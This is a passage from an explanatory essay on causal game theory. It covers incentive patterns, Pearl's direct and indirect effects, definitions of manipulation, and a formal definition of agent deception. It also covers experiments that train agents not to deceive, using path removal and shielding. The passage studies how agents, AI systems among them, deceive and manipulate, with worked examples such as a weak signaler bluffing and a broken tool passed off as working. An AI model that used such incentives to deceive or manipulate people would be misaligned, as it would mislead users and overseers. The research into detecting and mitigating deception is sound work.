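If the firm doesn't know about the lottery, it keeps its rule. Half the workers get a degree, which costs 1.5 on average, and receive an offer worth 5. A worker's expected payoff is 0.5 × (5 − 1.5) = 1.75. If the firm does know, it realizes that a degree is no evidence of temperament. It then hires everybody, because half of all workers are hard-working. A worker's expected payoff is then 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25.

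The same intervention can also have different results in different equilibria. Hammond and colleagues consider a worker who has to go to university, while the firm doesn't know that attendance is compulsory. In the equilibrium where nobody studies, nothing determines how the firm would treat a graduate, so the worker's expected payoff could be anything from −1.5 to 3.5. If the firm had known, it would have hired the graduates, and the worker's expected payoff would have been 3.5.

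Reasoning patterns concern the post-policy case, because a decision is motivated only if its options differ in value while the other agents keep to their rules. In the version of the gift game where Bob can't see whether he has the tool, he refuses to help, and giving it to him would lower Ann's payoff from 0 to −1. But if a contract obliged her to give it and Bob knew this, he would help and she would get 4. This gain comes from a change in Bob's rule, so no pattern for her decision about the tool corresponds to it. The modeler can capture the gain by adding an earlier decision whether to sign the contract in front of Bob, which has the manipulation pattern.

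### Pearl's direct effects

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that dates from 2001, separates the part of an effect that passes through intermediate variables from the part that doesn't. Let X change from x* to x, let Y be the outcome, and let Z stand for the variables in between. Write Y(x, z) for the outcome when X = x and Z = z, and Z(x) for the value that Z takes when X = x. The effects are as follows, averaged if chance is involved:

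- **Total effect:** Y(x, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))
- **Controlled direct effect:** Y(x, z) − Y(x*, z), for a value z that the analyst chooses
- **Natural direct effect:** Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))
- **Natural indirect effect:** Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))

In the gift game, X is Ann's decision and Z is Bob's. He helps if and only if he has the tool.

| Effect of giving the tool | On Ann's payoff | On Bob's payoff |
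|---|---|---|
| Total | 4 − 0 = 4 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Controlled direct, if Bob helps | 4 − 5 = −1 | 1 − (−2) = 3 |
| Controlled direct, if Bob refuses | −1 − 0 = −1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Natural direct | −1 − 0 = −1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Natural indirect | 5 − 0 = 5 | −2 − 0 = −2 |

For Ann, the natural effects of −1 and 5 add up to the total effect of 4, but for Bob they don't add up to the total, because the tool is worth something to him only if he helps. Pearl gives a similar example of a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the drug is zero, since without treatment the patient would take no aspirin.

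Bob's natural direct effect is also zero, yet Ann's manipulation works because the controlled effect on his payoff depends on what he does. The tool is worth 3 to him if he helps and nothing if he refuses. A cash gift of 2 doesn't persuade him because its controlled effect is 2 whether he helps or refuses.

Pearl applies the natural effects to a firm and its competitor. A firm considering concealing a decision needs to know the natural direct effect, which excludes the competitor's reaction. The value of bluffing the competitor into believing that the firm has made the decision is the natural indirect effect. For Ann, a secret gift is worth −1, and keeping the tool while convincing Bob that he has it would be worth 5.

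The direct effect pattern leaves out only paths through another decision, whereas both of Pearl's direct effects leave out paths through any intermediate variable. Suppose losing the tool lowers Ann's payoff by 1, but only by delaying her own repairs. If the modeler adds the delay as a chance node and holds every intermediate variable fixed, Pearl's direct effects of the gift on her payoff are zero. The pattern is still present, because no decision lies between the gift and her payoff on the path through the delay.

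An analyst can also define a causal effect as direct with respect to only some variables. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) gives an example of an effect that avoids one intermediate variable but passes through another. The direct effect pattern is closest to an effect that is direct with respect to decisions, so it doesn't matter how finely the modeler divides chance events.

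When agents disagree about the game, the effects on Bob's payoff have to come from his block, as with the broken tool that he thinks works. The manipulation pattern can therefore hold even if one of the effects it depends on exists only in Bob's beliefs.

### Two routes that cancel

A decision can't affect a payoff without a directed path to it, but a path only makes an effect possible. In another of Pearl's examples, a birth-control pill is suspected of causing thrombosis but also prevents pregnancy, which can cause thrombosis too. Suppose that among 1,000 women the pill directly causes 2 cases and prevents 200 pregnancies, each of which would have carried a 1 in 100 risk of thrombosis. Preventing those pregnancies prevents 2 cases, so the total effect is zero.

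The same thing happens in the gift game if giving away the tool lowers Ann's utility by 5 instead of 1. The help she gets in return is worth 5, so she ends up with 0 whether she gives the tool away or keeps it. Her decision has both direct effect and manipulation, but it isn't motivated. She should give the tool away if the loss is 4.9 and keep it if the loss is 5.1.

Antos and Pfeffer describe a reasoning pattern as a form of argument that can motivate a decision. Here, Ann has one argument for keeping the tool and one against, and they happen to balance. An analyst who knew only the total effect would miss both arguments and would not see that hiding the gift from Bob leaves only the one for keeping the tool.

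### Is the manipulation pattern manipulation?

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, questions what he identifies as the dominant view among philosophers, that manipulating people requires intentionally bypassing or subverting their rational capacities. Ann's gift does neither, because it works by Bob comparing his options and picking the better one. Wages and discounts have the same pattern, and nobody would normally call them manipulative. Antos and Pfeffer put "manipulated" in quotation marks when they explain the pattern, which they associate with reciprocity.

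*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four recurring elements in definitions of manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The path conditions capture only incentives. Carroll and colleagues test for an incentive to influence someone's behavior by looking for a path from an agent's action through that behavior to the agent's utility. The manipulation, signaling and revealing-denying patterns all include such a path. But an incentive isn't sufficient for manipulation in the ordinary sense, because an agent may not act on it. It isn't necessary either, because an untrained AI system could behave manipulatively by chance.

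Covertness most clearly separates the ordinary concept of manipulation from the pattern. Carroll and colleagues argue that influence people are aware of is persuasion if they assent to it and coercion if they don't. Coercion fits the manipulation pattern well because it leaves its victims with one acceptable option and relies on them to choose it rationally. Suppose Ann openly changes what Bob's options are worth by blocking his driveway and refusing to move her car until he helps her. Staying blocked in would lower his utility by 5 and helping would lower it by 2, so he helps.

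*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but notes that guilt trips can be manipulative without being hidden. In a MAID, a guilt trip makes refusing more unpleasant, so the pattern fits the ordinary meaning of "manipulation" in this case.

Recent definitions of manipulation still differ. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective that the user can't see. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) uses "manipulation" for influence through information. In its first example, a cautious player chooses the move with the best guaranteed payoff. The opponent reveals something that changes this choice, and gets a payoff of 3 instead of 2. In Pfeffer and Gal's classification, this kind of influence belongs under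 signaling or revealing-denying.

### Where deception fits

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition of deception that Ward and others developed for structural causal games. These are causal games in which each variable is a fixed function of its parents and some random noise, so that they can also answer counterfactual questions. Agent S deceives agent T about a statement if three conditions hold:

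1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes the statement, and it is false.
3. S doesn't believe it.

The definition infers beliefs from behavior. T believes a statement if T acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the statement was false. S intends an outcome if the outcome is S's reason for choosing one policy over another, so that S would be willing to switch to the other policy if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

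In their first example, a signaler is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It can defend or retreat, and a target that sees only this choice then decides whether to attack. The signaler gets 2 if the target does not attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaler or sparing a strong one, and 0 otherwise. In equilibrium the signaler always defends, and the target would attack only if the signaler retreated.

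A weak signaler that defends is deceiving the target. The target acts as though the signaler were strong, and would attack if it could see the weakness. The signaler knows it is weak and defends only to prevent an attack. If it were safe from attack either way, it would retreat and get 3 instead of 2. The pattern is signaling. There is no manipulation, because defending doesn't change what an attack is worth to the target.

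Deception can also have the manipulation pattern. Suppose Ann's tool works with probability 0.9, and only she can see whether it does. Helping with the tool is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 to Bob on average, so he helps whenever she gives it to him. She therefore gives it to him even if it's broken. In that case, she intends him to help, and he acts as though the tool works, but she knows that it doesn't.

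This case also shows that the formal definition is broader than the informal one that Sahbane and colleagues start from, which defines deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief. The three conditions require Ann to cause Bob's decision, but they don't require her to cause his false belief that the tool works, which he may have held long before she gave it to him.

The table compares the weak signaler and the broken tool with three other cases. In one, Bob finds a working tool on his doorstep and thinks it came from his landlord. He would help even if he knew the truth, so he doesn't hold the false belief in the sense the definition requires.

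| Case | Pattern | What the other agent doesn't know | Deception | Other agent's payoff with the influence, and without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working tool, given openly | Manipulation | Nothing relevant | No | 1, 0 |
| Working tool, left on the doorstep | Manipulation | Who left it | No | 1, 0 |
| Broken tool | Manipulation | That it's broken | Yes | −2, 0 |
| Blocked driveway | Manipulation | Nothing relevant | No | −2, 0 |
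| Weak signaler defends | Signaling | That the signaler is weak | Yes | 0, 1 |

The pattern doesn't determine intent either. In the original gift game, Ann intends Bob to help, because she would keep the tool if his help were guaranteed. Suppose instead that the tool is clutter and getting rid of it is worth 1 to her. She would then give it away even if his help were guaranteed, so his help is a welcome side effect. The three paths for manipulation are present in both cases.

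The definition of intent is disputed. Hammond and colleagues adapt one by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, which requires an intended outcome to be the best of those the action could produce. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives the counterexample of an algorithm whose best outcome is for the user to fall asleep, which the algorithm can't influence. The older definition implies that the algorithm intends the user to watch only in the cases where the user falls asleep, which is the reverse of the correct result.

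### Classifying reasons without judging them

One can reply that the patterns classify reasons for acting and were never meant to judge them. *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games* examines what must hold for an agent to care about its decision, and a swindler and an honest employer may care for structurally similar reasons. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, separates what "manipulation" means from its moral status, and holds that philosophy still lacks a broad theory to answer either question. The path conditions don't depend on either answer. The reply is a good one, but it means that finding "manipulation" in a diagram is not by itself grounds for objection.

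Blocks can supply some of the missing information, because they record what Ann thinks Bob believes. If her reason for acting depends on an edge or a payoff that is in his block but not in her own model, she is relying on what she thinks is his mistake. This test identifies the broken tool case but not the blocked driveway case. It also doesn't settle whether she is doing anything wrong, since a poker player profits from other people's mistakes too.

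Treating every such path as a fault can have drawbacks, as Sahbane and colleagues found when they trained agents not to deceive. Their first method removes the path from the agent's decision to the target's during training. Manipulation, signaling and revealing-denying all require such a path, so the method rules out teaching and honest persuasion along with deceit. Their second method, shielding, checks each candidate policy against the definition of deception and rejects only those that meet it.

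In the game with the strong and weak signalers, both methods produced the best honest policy. In a second game, the target guesses a number from 0 to 2 that only the agent can see. The agent's payoff depends entirely on the guess, and one time in ten the agent would gain more from a particular wrong guess. With the path removed, the agent had no way to affect its payoff and learned nothing, whereas with shielding it learned to report the number truthfully. However, shielding needs an honest policy to start from. The program also checked every possible situation in these very small games, and doing so might be impractical in larger ones.
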